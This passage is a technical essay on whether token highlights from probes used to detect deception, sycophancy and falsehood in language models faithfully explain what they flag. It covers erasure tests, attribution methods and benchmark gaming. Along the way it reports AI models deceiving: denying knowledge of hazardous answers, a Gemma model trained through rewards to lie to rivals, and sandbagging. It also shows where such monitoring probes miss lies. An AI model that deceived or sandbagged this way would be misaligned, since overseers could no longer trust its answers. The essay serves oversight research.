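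On Bajwa and Poesio's new data, the attention probe did worse than mean-pooled logistic regression for deception and high stakes, and better only for sycophancy. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of probe had different training settings, but it suggests there is little reason to treat the attention weights as explanations except for sycophancy.

The sycophancy heatmap looks ideal because it puts the most weight on the word that repeats the user's mistake, but Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't check whether the probe detects sycophancy or mere repetition. An honest reply to a user who is right also repeats the user's claim, and such replies make up 29% of their non-sycophantic examples. A probe that detected only repetition would tie sycophantic replies with that 29% and rank them above the other 71%, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. The attention probe scored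 0.974 on held-out examples of the training kind, so it had learned something more than repetition. On arithmetic, a topic it had not seen, it scored 0.861. If honest agreement is about as common there, repetition alone could account for nearly all of that score, and a probe that detected only repetition would highlight the same word.

### Equally good probes with different colours

A mean-pooled linear probe has no attention weights, and its token scores add up exactly to its verdict. Unfortunately, many different sets of token scores can add up to the same verdict. Take a probe direction *w* and a second vector *u* for which *u*·*h̄* = 0, where *h̄* is the average activation of any training text. Replacing *w* with *w* + *u* changes no training verdict, because

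(*w* + *u*)·*h̄* = *w*·*h̄*

Each token's score changes by *u*·*h*ᵢ, which can be nonzero as long as the changes cancel out within each text. In the running example, "London" could fall from 2.6 to 1.1 and "France" could rise from 0.1 to 1.6, and the verdict would still be 0.2.

Vectors like *u* are plentiful when an activation contains more numbers than there are training texts. Bajwa and Poesio trained their deception probes on about 490 texts, and each activation in their model has 4,096 numbers, which leaves at least 3,600 independent directions for such vectors. Logistic regression still returns a single answer because it penalises large weights, which favours the shortest vector that fits the training labels, regardless of which words are deceptive.

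Testing on held-out examples may not distinguish the candidates either. Both of Bajwa and Poesio's mean-pooled deception probes separated the held-out pairs perfectly, yet their directions had opposite effects when the researchers used them to steer the model on AI Liar. Raising the steering strength from −2 to +2 made the model more inclined to call the transcripts deceptive with the difference-of-means direction, and less inclined with the logistic regression direction. The effects were small, at most 0.09 on a scale where 1 is the full gap between honest and deceptive transcripts.

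Published heatmaps are often untidy. In the token scores that Apollo Research displayed for its deception probes, some answers alternate between high and low scores, and others score high almost throughout. Neither pattern helps a reader find the lie. The scatter might reflect the model accurately if the model represents deception at many points in an answer, but then probes trained for the same purpose on different data should produce the same scatter. Apollo's probes don't seem to, since those trained on role-play gave different patterns from those trained on honest and deceptive instructions.

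A small test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open-weight model, had a more damaging result. It used pairs of answers such as "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is London" and the same sentence with "Paris". A mean-pooled probe gave its highest score to the same token in both the true and the false answer. Weakening the penalty on large weights made the highlights sharper, but they fell on the wrong words, so a sharp heatmap doesn't show that a probe is good.

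The choice of which tokens to average can matter just as much. In an experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two probes were trained on the same role-played dialogues, one using the average over the whole response and the other the average over its last four tokens. Both then ranked 912 honest and deceptive answers from tests of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Replacing each answer with a fixed sentence that kept only the selected option moved the probes' AUROCs in opposite directions, from 0.221 to 0.428 for the first and from 0.577 to 0.385 for the second. The replacement also removed the model's reasoning, so formatting may not be the cause, and the experiment compared scores for whole answers, not token highlights.

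Changing the topic of the training data also changes the probe direction. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise wrong answers on seven datasets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The probes for two sets of general-knowledge questions had a similarity above 0.7, and each worked well on the other's questions. When the researchers forced the probes to use few of the activation's 3,584 numbers, most pairs shared less than 15% of the numbers they used.

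"Orthogonal" is a bit strong. Two random directions in a space that large would nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.3 is a real resemblance. These probes read only the end of an answer and produce no heatmaps, but applying two probes with a cosine of 0.3 to every token would produce noticeably different heatmaps.

Even probes for truth and falsehood do not learn opposite directions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cosines between the two directions, averaged over 16 language models, and none is close to −1, the value for exact opposites. The probes that generalised better were further from opposite. A tool that highlights words scoring low on truth might therefore mark different words from one that highlights words scoring high on falsehood.

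### What disagreement can prove

When two probes colour a text differently, one of them may simply be bad. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that in early layers, probes trained to detect truth mostly pick up whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. At layer 7, a direction that depends on negation explains about 0.38 of the truth-related variance, compared with roughly 0.1 for a direction that works for both kinds of sentence. Probes from late layers are also more alike in direction than those from early layers. A disagreement between an early probe and a late one would therefore be a reason to distrust only the early one.

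Poor training may also cause scattered scores. The scattered colours on Qwen2.5-0.5B came from a probe trained only on averages. A probe trained on labels for individual tokens did much better on the same kind of answer, which suggests that scattered scores are not inevitable. Agreement between probes is also limited evidence, because two probes trained on the same flawed data can make the same mistake.

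Two probes could also disagree and both be right. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) models truth as a cone, which contains every combination

*λ*₁*v*₁ + … + *λ*ₖ*v*ₖ, with each *λ*ᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

The vectors *v*₁ to *v*ₖ are perpendicular to one another, and moving activations along any direction in the cone is supposed to strengthen truthful behaviour. A probe aligned with *v*₁ and another aligned with *v*₂ would therefore have a cosine similarity of zero, even though both track truth. This is a geometric version of Wiegreffe and Pinter's point about exclusivity. It is a stronger defence of the probes than of the highlights, because an overseer who sees only the first probe's heatmap could miss words that the second probe would have highlighted.

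There is decent evidence that probes can find something more general than the quirks of one model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) describe each text by the angles between its activations and those of a few hundred reference texts. This gives different models a common set of coordinates, so a probe trained on one model can run on another without retraining. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC. For predicting the correct option in two-choice questions, AUROC fell only from 0.994 to 0.992 on SciQ, a set of science questions, but from 0.891 to 0.725 on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

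A probe fitted to accidental features of one model's activations would not transfer like this, but a probe might if it had learned a superficial cue that every model encodes from the same text. These probes also score a single position or an average over many, so their success doesn't show that they would highlight the right tokens.

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) examines token highlights for probes that identify how two things are related. It compares TokenScore, which traces the probe's evidence back to individual tokens, with a gradient method and average attention weights. In a manual inspection of cases where the probe was correct, TokenScore peaked on relevant words such as "crosses" more often than the other two methods did. This tests plausibility, since a person decided which words were relevant. A second check gives the highlights more support.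 The high-scoring tokens matched only weakly with the words most characteristic of each relation, so the probes were probably not just spotting vocabulary.

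## The view that the answer depends on what is being explained

On a third view, the claim that a highlight is faithful is neither true nor false until someone specifies what the highlight is supposed to be faithful to. Both sides can be right about the same heatmap, because the additive sum concerns the probe's arithmetic, while most of the sceptics' evidence concerns what the probe has learned to detect.

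In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) defend a version of this view for explanations of ordinary prediction models. They treat faithfulness as a kind of accuracy, which can be checked only when there is a definite claim to test. A set of highlighted words doesn't provide one, because some readers will take it to mean that the prediction depends on those words, and others that those words alone would be enough for the prediction.

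The two readings can give opposite answers. With maximum pooling and a threshold of 1, the score for "London" is enough for the probe to flag the example sentence, but so is the score for the full stop. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of three standard measures of faithfulness can similarly rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the question has a definite answer once someone specifies the claim, the comparisons relevant to it and how to combine them.

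### Three possible targets

A probe's highlight could explain the probe's verdict, the model's representation of falsity or the model's behaviour. Each calls for a different experiment.

| Target | What the highlight would show | Intervention that tests it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe's verdict | Which tokens produced the probe's score | Replace the activations at the highlighted tokens and recompute the score | The score moves no more than when the replaced activations are at uncoloured tokens |
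| The model's representation of falsity | Where the model encodes that something is false | Change whether the text is false while holding wording, likelihood and instructions fixed, then do the reverse | The colours follow the wording, likelihood or instructions instead of the falsity |
| The model's behaviour | Which activations affect what the model writes | Change the highlighted activations along the probe direction and let the model continue | The output changes no more than after equally large changes in random directions |

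*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) likewise argues that researchers should name the quantity they want to measure before choosing a method. A probe's accuracy measures whether a property is decodable from the activations, while an intervention measures how the output changes when someone alters those activations. In the paper's example, a probe that predicts refusals from one layer supports the claim that refusal is decodable there, but not that the model represents refusal there. By that standard, a probe's AUROC, however high, could not establish that a highlight is faithful to the model's representation.

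Each heatmap concerns a single text, which creates a further difficulty. An intervention that changes answers on average over many prompts may not have changed the answer for that text. Joshi and colleagues class claims about a single case as counterfactual and require stronger evidence for them than an average effect.

Representation is the hardest of the three targets to define. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's 2023 proposal that activations represent a property only relative to a task, and only if the system uses the information they carry about that property to perform the task. Representation and behaviour remain separate targets under this definition, because a model could use a falsity signal when a user asks it to judge a statement and ignore the same signal when it writes its own answer. The 2025 paper objects that building the task into the definition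 makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful as explanations.

### Faithful to one target and not another

Token highlights can show exactly what a probe's score is based on, even when that evidence is only a correlate of falsity. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests show that it knows. They had models play deceptive and honest characters, and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a detector. The detector scores a reply by its average activation, so its token highlights would add up exactly to the reply's score.

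One version of the detector was built by contrasting characters who deny knowledge they have with honest ones. It flagged nearly every reply that said "I do not know", whether or not the denial was true. This shortcut can score well, because 125 of the 139 lies from Llama-3.3-70B were denials, and a rule that checks only for a denial reaches an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Al Zami and colleagues then compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." At the model's middle layer, every detector built from characters scored within the range that random directions reach. A heatmap from such a detector might well colour the words of the denial in honest replies as well as in lies, where the colouring would look right.

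They had more success with a direction built from questions, half of which the model could answer and half of which nobody could. They inserted the same denials after both kinds. The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. This is better evidence of a representation, but a text classifier could still tell the two kinds of question apart 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect the type of question before the denial.

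Jayabahu found an even clearer failure in the game with allies and rivals. The true value and the value the model should report are always the same with allies and opposite with rivals, so a probe trained to predict the secret value only from conversations with allies could be tracking either. On a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value in conversations with rivals, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 for the true value at the same layer. Each probe used only the activation just before the answer, so a highlight there would fully account for either probe's output.

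Conversely, a model may have a real representation that it doesn't use in its answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a model may encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one. A highlight on the wrong answer could then correctly indicate that the model represents it as false, even though that representation didn't determine what the model wrote.

Experiments that remove parts of a model's activations also show that a probe's score can change without much change in the model's behaviour, and vice versa. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found components that strongly affected a truth probe's score but rarely affected the model's answer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports an intervention that flipped every output but barely changed the probe's score.

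### Degrees and tolerances

Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to judge faithfulness by degree rather than with a yes-or-no verdict. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so it must differ from that reasoning for some inputs, and a determined critic will always find one. They consider this kind of disproof unproductive, since a method might be good enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

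Their argument is persuasive for representation and behaviour, but not for the verdict of a mean-pooled linear probe, because the token scores determine that verdict exactly. A grade of faithfulness also has to specify what is being explained, since the same heatmap could get full marks for the probe's verdict and very low marks for the model's behaviour.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make the degree explicit. They define faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. The explanation is a set of scores, for example one for each input token, and for every intervention in the family it must satisfy

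|Δℓ_y − Δ̂ℓ_y| ≤ ξ

- ℓ_y is the model's raw score for producing the token *y*, before conversion to a probability.
- Δℓ_y is the observed change in that score when researchers carry out the intervention and run the model again.
- Δ̂ℓ_y is the change that the explanation's scores predict, without running the altered model.
- ξ is the tolerance, the largest gap between prediction and observation that still counts as agreement. If ξ is 0, every prediction must be exact.

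Madsen and colleagues add a condition they call validity: the model must have been trained to handle this kind of intervention. If a model has never seen text with missing words, deleting a word may change its output because the input is unusual rather than because the word was important.

The formula can describe highlights if the probe's verdict *S* replaces ℓ_y. Suppose the activation at "Paris" in "The capital of France is Paris." scores −1.6. A researcher copies it into the position of "London", which scored 2.6, and leaves the other six activations unchanged. With mean pooling, the token scores predict a change in *S* of (−1.6 − 2.6)/7 = −0.6, and the verdict falls from 0.2 to −0.4, as predicted. For this family of interventions, the highlights satisfy the formula even with a tolerance of 0.

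Now suppose the researcher edits the word in the text and runs the model again. The activation at the full stop depends on the earlier words, so its score changes too, say from 1.9 to −1.6. The verdict falls by 1.1, but the edited word's score accounts for only 0.6 of that. The same colours now meet the definition only if the tolerance is at least 0.5, even though the probe, the sentence and the target are unchanged.

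Madsen and colleagues conclude that probes violate agreement, because activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. The objection is fair when ℓ_y is the model's output, but as the example shows, it doesn't hold when the target is the probe's verdict. Their remedy is to build the sum into their model, Steerling-8B. It passes its predictions through a layer of named concepts whose contributions, plus a remainder, add up exactly to ℓ_y.

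Even then, the concepts can be misnamed. If a concept called "sports" also encodes gender, its score may correctly predict the effect of editing it, but the name misleads the reader. Madsen and colleagues call correct prediction causal faithfulness and correct naming semantic faithfulness. A probe's highlights can likewise have accurate scores but be wrongly labelled "false".

The definition is precise, but it doesn't specify which interventions or tolerance to use, and a careless choice makes it trivial. If no intervention in the family changes the output by more than ξ, an explanation that gives every token a score of zero counts as faithful.

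### Does naming the target settle the dispute?

Specifying what is being explained settles part of the dispute. A defender who relies on the additive sum is making a claim about the probe's verdict, while a sceptic who finds that a probe reacts to instructions is making a compatible claim about the model's representation. They still disagree about what the highlight colours track when falsity appears without its usual correlates, or the correlates appear without falsity. Specifying the target shows which experiments would resolve that disagreement.

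Someone also has to choose the target of the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues think the intended use can justify this choice, and they test the idea on the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The official interpretation of the rules requires the stated reasons to describe factors "actually considered or scored", which rules out reasons that merely sound sensible. The rules and their purposes justify some choices about how to evaluate a notice but leave others open. The reader of a heatmap usually has only its label as a guide to what it explains.

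Their account may also fit the dispute about probes less well than it fits their own cases. The eight measures they analyse all rely on the same kind of evidence, the model's outputs on original and altered inputs. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish disagreement among such measures from a deeper kind, about which facts an explanation has to match. The choice between representation and behaviour seems to be a disagreement of the deeper kind. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research should seek explanations whose steps match the model's internal mechanisms as well as its outputs. For anyone who accepts this, "faithful" means by default faithful to those mechanisms, so a highlight that is faithful only to the probe falls short.

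A blunter reply is that the overseer has already chosen what is being explained. Someone who sees a phrase highlighted in red and thinks "the model knows this is false" is making a claim about the model's representation. Learning later that the colours were faithful to the probe does little to support that claim.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) supports this reply with systems in which one component selects some words and another makes a prediction from those words alone. By the usual standard, the selected words are a faithful explanation, since the predictor had no other input. But the selector could make the decision itself and signal it through the pattern of its selections, for instance by choosing early words for one answer and late words for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier on the patterns without the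 words, and for one system it predicted the decisions on film reviews with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They note that this doesn't prove the predictor used the pattern, only that it could have. They conclude that an explanation must be accurate as its readers will understand it.

This seems right for oversight. Relabelling the colours "high probe score" would make the display more accurate, but an overseer cares about the score only as evidence of something else.

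Even "the model knows this is false" runs together two properties, being false and being false in the model's judgement. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated them by asking four models whether their own answers were correct, and keeping only confident judgements. Suppose that being correct shifts the average activation by a vector *p*, and that the model's endorsement shifts it by *q*. A direction that runs from wrong, rejected answers to correct, endorsed ones is then *p* + *q*. The average difference between wrong answers that the model endorses and correct answers that it rejects is *q* − *p*, so their scores differ by

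(*p* + *q*)·(*q* − *p*) = |*q*|² − |*p*|²

When correctness and the model's own judgement conflict, the probe's score follows whichever signal is larger. In Lu's experiments this was usually the model's judgement, so the probe gave higher correctness scores to wrong answers that the model endorsed than to right answers that it rejected. Directions fitted to correctness labels alone did the same in all eight tests of transfer between mathematics and film questions. These conflicts were deliberately selected, and the two properties agree in most answers. But a probe of this kind would tend to leave a false statement uncoloured whenever the model judged it true, so it could suit an overseer looking for lies and fail one looking for errors.

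## What happens when the highlighted tokens are erased

The most direct test of a highlight is to remove the highlighted tokens and see whether the score falls. Researchers have tested explanations of text classifiers this way for years, and have found serious flaws in the method. Probes complicate the test because a researcher can remove either a token from the text or only its activation, and the same highlight can pass one test and fail the other.

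### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues gave the test its standard form. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that a classifier gives to its prediction for the text *x*, and let *r* be the highlighted tokens. Then

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)

All the probabilities are for the class that the classifier predicted from the full text. Comprehensiveness should be high, because losing real evidence should make the classifier less confident. Sufficiency should be low, because real evidence should support the prediction on its own. (Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.)

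Either metric can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when erasing the highlighted tokens raises the classifier's confidence, which counts against the highlight. Sufficiency is negative when confidence is higher with the highlighted tokens alone than with the whole text, which happens when the other tokens dilute the evidence or support another class.

Both metrics depend on how many tokens the highlight covers. When a method gives every token a score, DeYoung and colleagues therefore erase the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. They also report the same average for random scores, and a comprehensiveness score means little without this baseline. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.129 for attention weights, 0.142 for gradients and 0.187 for LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Random highlights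 scored 0.058, almost half as much as attention weights, even though attention weights agreed best with the words people had marked.

Both metrics remain in use. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to six language models and notes that many researchers now replace tokens instead of deleting them.

### Two ways to erase a token

For a probe, *m* is the probe's probability of "false". In activation erasure, the researcher runs the language model once, drops or replaces the activations at the chosen positions, and recomputes the probe's score. In input erasure, the researcher deletes or replaces the tokens in the text and runs the language model again, so every later activation can change.

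Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, use a similar pair of operations to produce the correct answers for training language models to describe their own processing. For activation erasure, they use patching, as Marks and Tegmark do, so the model's answer can change. But when a probe is the last step, activation erasure changes only the probe's score.

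Suppose a mean-pooled probe now gives the tokens in "The capital of France is London." these scores: 0 for "The", 0.1 for "capital", 0 for "of", 0.2 for "France", 0.1 for "is", 3.0 for "London" and 3.6 for the full stop. They average 1.0, which converts to a probability of 0.73.

| Kind of erasure | Change | Average score | Probability of "false" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.00 | 0.73 | |
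| Activation | Drop the full stop | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Activation | Drop "London" | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Activation | Drop both | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Activation | Keep only those two | 3.30 | 0.96 | −0.23 |
| Input | "Paris" for "London" (last two tokens now score 0.1 each) | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Input | "!" for the full stop (new mark scores 3.5) | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

The full stop is the most strongly highlighted token, and dropping its activation lowers the probability more than dropping any other single activation. But replacing it with an exclamation mark in the text barely changes the probability, because the exclamation mark's activation can contain information from the same false statement. Dropping the activation for "London" also lowers the probability, but correcting the word in the text lowers it three times as much, because the correction also removes the signal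 from the full stop.

The two results for the full stop are consistent. Its activation supplies more of the score than any other, but the punctuation is not what makes the sentence false. A reader can therefore take the colour to mean that much of the score came from that position, but not that the full stop caused the high score.

Input erasure can also show that the probe's verdict depends on a token the highlight leaves almost uncoloured. Dropping the activation at "France" raises the probability slightly, to 0.76, because its score is below average. But replacing "France" with "England" would make the sentence true. If "London" and the full stop then scored 0.1 each and "England" scored 0.2, the probability would fall to 0.52, just as it does with "Paris". The low score at "France" is not a probe error, because the model reaches that word before the sentence contains a mistake.

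The example also shows why researchers should erase several tokens together. The falls from erasing the full stop and "London" separately sum to 0.16, but erasing both together gives a fall of 0.21, because each token partly makes up for the loss of the other. For highlights of one, two and three tokens, comprehensiveness is 0.09, 0.21 and 0.22, an average of 0.17. The third token, "France", adds less than 0.01. The percentages that DeYoung and colleagues use suit long documents better, since even 10% of this sentence is less than one token.

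### Why activation erasure almost always succeeds

A passing result from activation erasure looks like evidence for the highlight, but with a mean-pooled linear probe the mathematics guarantees it. Suppose the probe averages *n* token scores to get the verdict *S*, and a researcher drops *k* tokens whose own average score is *s̄*. The verdict falls by

*k*(*s̄* − *S*)/(*n* − *k*)

In the example, dropping the two brightest tokens gives 2 × (3.3 − 1.0)/5 = 0.92, which is the fall from 1.00 to 0.08 in the table. The formula gives a positive number whenever the dropped tokens score above average. For any fixed *k*, the fall is largest when they are the *k* highest-scoring tokens, which the highlight colours. Sufficiency is likewise negative for any highlight of above-average tokens, and for a fixed *k* it is lowest when they are the *k* highest-scoring ones.

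A random baseline doesn't help, because dropping activations at random leaves the mean score unchanged in expectation, while dropping any set of above-average tokens lowers it. Replacing the activations with zeros or with a typical activation doesn't help either, because every erased token then gets the same substitute score and the brightest tokens still lose the most. A probe with random weights would pass all these tests. Activation erasure can still reveal errors in the display, such as colours with the wrong sign or shifted by one token.

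The guarantee disappears with attention pooling. If a token has weight *α* and value *v*, and the remaining weights grow in proportion so that they again sum to one, dropping it lowers the verdict by

*α*(*v* − *S*)/(1 − *α*)

In the earlier attention example, the full stop had the largest weight, 0.60, and the largest contribution, 1.14 out of 1.93. Dropping it would raise the score slightly, to 1.98, because its value of 1.9 was just below the overall score. Dropping "London" would lower the score to 1.64. Activation erasure therefore ranks the tokens differently from heatmaps of either weights or contributions. It also avoids the problem of where to set zero, since adding a constant to every value raises *S* by the same amount before and after a token is dropped. For attention probes, colouring tokens by how much the score falls when each is dropped would be better than colouring them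 by weight.

Erasing an activation is also informative when nonlinear layers follow it. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, trained a small module to edit a model's activations so that the model responded as if someone had added a suggestion to the prompt or removed one. They then cancelled the edit at a single position, reran the later layers and measured how much of the intended change was lost. For each text, they tested five positions that an attribution method ranked highly and five random ones. The median correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.58 for one model and 0.68 for the other.

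Im and colleagues also checked whether larger edits simply had larger effects. Edit size alone gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53, so for the second model the attribution method was only moderately better than measuring size. Many of the method's top-ranked positions were spaces, line breaks and punctuation marks, so the bright full stop in the example is realistic.

### Attribution methods that have to agree

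Developers could also try to support a heatmap by showing that several attribution methods, which divide a model's output among its inputs, produce the same one. Three popular methods start from a reference, such as the average activation.

- Gradient × input multiplies the activation's difference from the reference by the gradient.
- Integrated gradients does the same with the average gradient along a straight line from the reference to the actual activation.
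- SHAP averages the effect of adding an input over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive.

With a mean-pooled linear probe, the gradient for every token's activation is *w*/*n*, wherever along the line a researcher measures it. The effect of adding one token also doesn't depend on which others are present. All three methods therefore give token *i* the same share:

*w*·(*h*ᵢ − *h*_ref)/*n* = (*s*ᵢ − *s*_ref)/*n*

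This is the token's score minus a constant, divided by the number of tokens. The three methods agree because they all do the same calculation. The gradient alone is even less useful, since it is identical at every token and would colour the whole sentence evenly.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) derive this identity for a linear probe on GPT-2 Small in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, and they rightly treat the perfect agreement as a check on their code. The probe classifies film-review sentences as positive or negative using features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a combination of many features, most of which are zero.

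Xie and Al-Moubayed then trained a small nonlinear probe, for which the attribution methods can disagree. Their feature rankings still correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. To test whether the top-ranked features mattered to GPT-2, they increased 116 features one at a time and measured how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The best correlation between an attribution and the size of the effect was 0.28, and no method reliably predicted the direction. The methods therefore agreed with each other much more than with the measured effects. However, the low correlations don't show that the methods explained the probe incorrectly, because the experiment tested GPT-2 rather than the probe.

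The identity holds only if the attribution stops at the activations the probe uses. Tracing the score back to the words of the prompt means passing through the language model's nonlinear layers. The TokenScore method in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* traces the score part of the way back. Its probe uses the outputs of attention components at one position, just before the model writes a name. Each output is a weighted sum over the current and earlier positions, so the probe's score splits exactly among those positions. The paper states that these shares explain the probe's decision, not the language model's computation. The shares also treat the attention weights as fixed, but changing a word in the prompt could change them, so a token's share may not match the effect of erasing that token.

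A large contribution can be uninformative about the case at hand. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) divided credit for GPT-2 Small's output among its components on a task where the model must work out which of two people received something. Components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, including matched prompts without the task. Components that earlier interventions had linked to the task mostly lost credit on the matched prompts. Those in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the main contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often.

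Comparing the true and false versions of a sentence also works for token colours. In the invented example, the full stop scores 3.6 after "London" and 0.1 after "Paris", so its colour depends on whether the sentence is false. If it scored 3.6 after both, it would still be the brightest token and still pass activation erasure, but its score would be a constant that the probe adds to every sentence. Subtracting each token's score in the true version from its score in the false version would remove that constant from the heatmap.

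### Erased text is unfamiliar text

Input erasure avoids the circularity of activation erasure, but a score may fall only because the altered text is strange. This problem motivates the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues.

Erasing part of an input can lower a model's accuracy simply by making the input unfamiliar, and the clearest demonstration comes from images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with a constant colour. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered pictures therefore still held most of the useful information, and most of the original drop came from unfamiliar input.

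Their remedy, called ROAR, removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest from both the training and test pictures, trains a new model and measures its accuracy. They tested it on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four informative, using a ranking that deliberately put those four last. Without retraining, removing the useless inputs quickly reduced accuracy, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative inputs began to be removed. On real photographs, several popular explanation methods did no better than random rankings.

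ROAR is practical for highlights because retraining a probe takes little compute, but it tests what a new probe can learn from the remaining tokens, which can differ from what the original probe used. In the running example, a new probe trained without the activation at "London" could rely on the full stop and lose no accuracy, even though "London" contributed 3.0 of the original total of 7.0. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that inputs can be redundant, and remove progressively more of the picture to look for a sudden drop in accuracy. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR's scores are persistently biased towards blurry maps.

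Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give a subtler version of the objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. When a researcher replaces some tokens and a trained model's output changes, the replacement certainly caused the change. But readers expect a highlight to reflect what the model learned from its data, and the model's response to unfamiliar text depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights. They imagine a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the one word in an input leaves only a mask token, which never appeared in training, so every importance score depends on an output that the data did not shape.

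To make erased text familiar to the model, they added a copy of each training text with most of its tokens removed and the same label. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. Comprehensiveness for the best highlights found by random search then fell on every dataset in their main comparison, including a drop from 56 points to 32 on one set of yes-or-no questions. A large part of the original score may therefore have come from the erased text being unlike the original training data.

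Adding erased text to the training of a large chat model is rarely practical, so the choice of replacement matters more. In BERT, an older model that learns by filling in masked words, Hase and colleagues found that the two least damaging replacements were a mask token and hiding the removed tokens from attention. The opposite holds for a chat model. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured the share of altered film-review sentences to which a small instruction-tuned Gemma model assigned a lower probability than to 99% of the originals. Depending on which method chose the tokens, the share was 93–99% with mask tokens, 63–81% with tokens hidden from attention, and 20–81% with deletion. It was 1–11% when a second language model filled the gaps with fluent words.

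Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh built a test on these fluent replacements. They mask the highest-ranked 10% of tokens and have the second model fill the gaps so that the prediction changes. If the prediction stays the same, they mask another 10%, up to half the text. A good ranking should change the prediction with less masking. For a Gemma model trained on short film-review sentences, a simple gradient method needed about 34% of tokens masked on average, and random choice needed about 45%. Integrated gradients needed 46% and SHAP 44%, so neither was meaningfully better than random choice.

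The objection applies less to activation erasure, because the text stays intact and the model produced every remaining activation, but their average can still be unusual. Keeping only "London" and the full stop gives an average score of 3.3, which may be higher than that of any whole sentence in the probe's training data. The resulting probability of 0.96 shouldn't be treated as a realistic level of confidence, although a linear probe's score still changes predictably outside its usual range.

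### Scores that rise without better explanations

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed that erasure scores can rise sharply without any improvement in the highlights. They trained a second classifier to recognise whether an input was an ordinary text, the highlighted tokens alone, or the text without them. Ordinary texts went to the original model. The system gave the original prediction a probability of zero when the highlighted tokens were missing and one when only those tokens remained.

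| Data | Source of highlights | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Film reviews | Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Film reviews | Random | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Yes-or-no questions | Integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 |

Accuracy on ordinary texts did not change. The result for random highlights casts the most doubt on the metric, because with the trick they scored better than every real method did without it.

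I would not trust raw scores, even if nobody would do this by accident and a linear probe is too simple to hide such a detector.

A developer can raise comprehensiveness simply by doubling all of a probe's weights and its constant. This doubles every score but doesn't change the order of the tokens or any classification at a threshold of zero. In the running example, the original probability would rise from 0.73 to 0.88, and dropping the two brightest activations would lower it to 0.54. Comprehensiveness would therefore rise from 0.21 to 0.34 for the same highlight. Weakening the penalty on large weights during training can have a similar effect.

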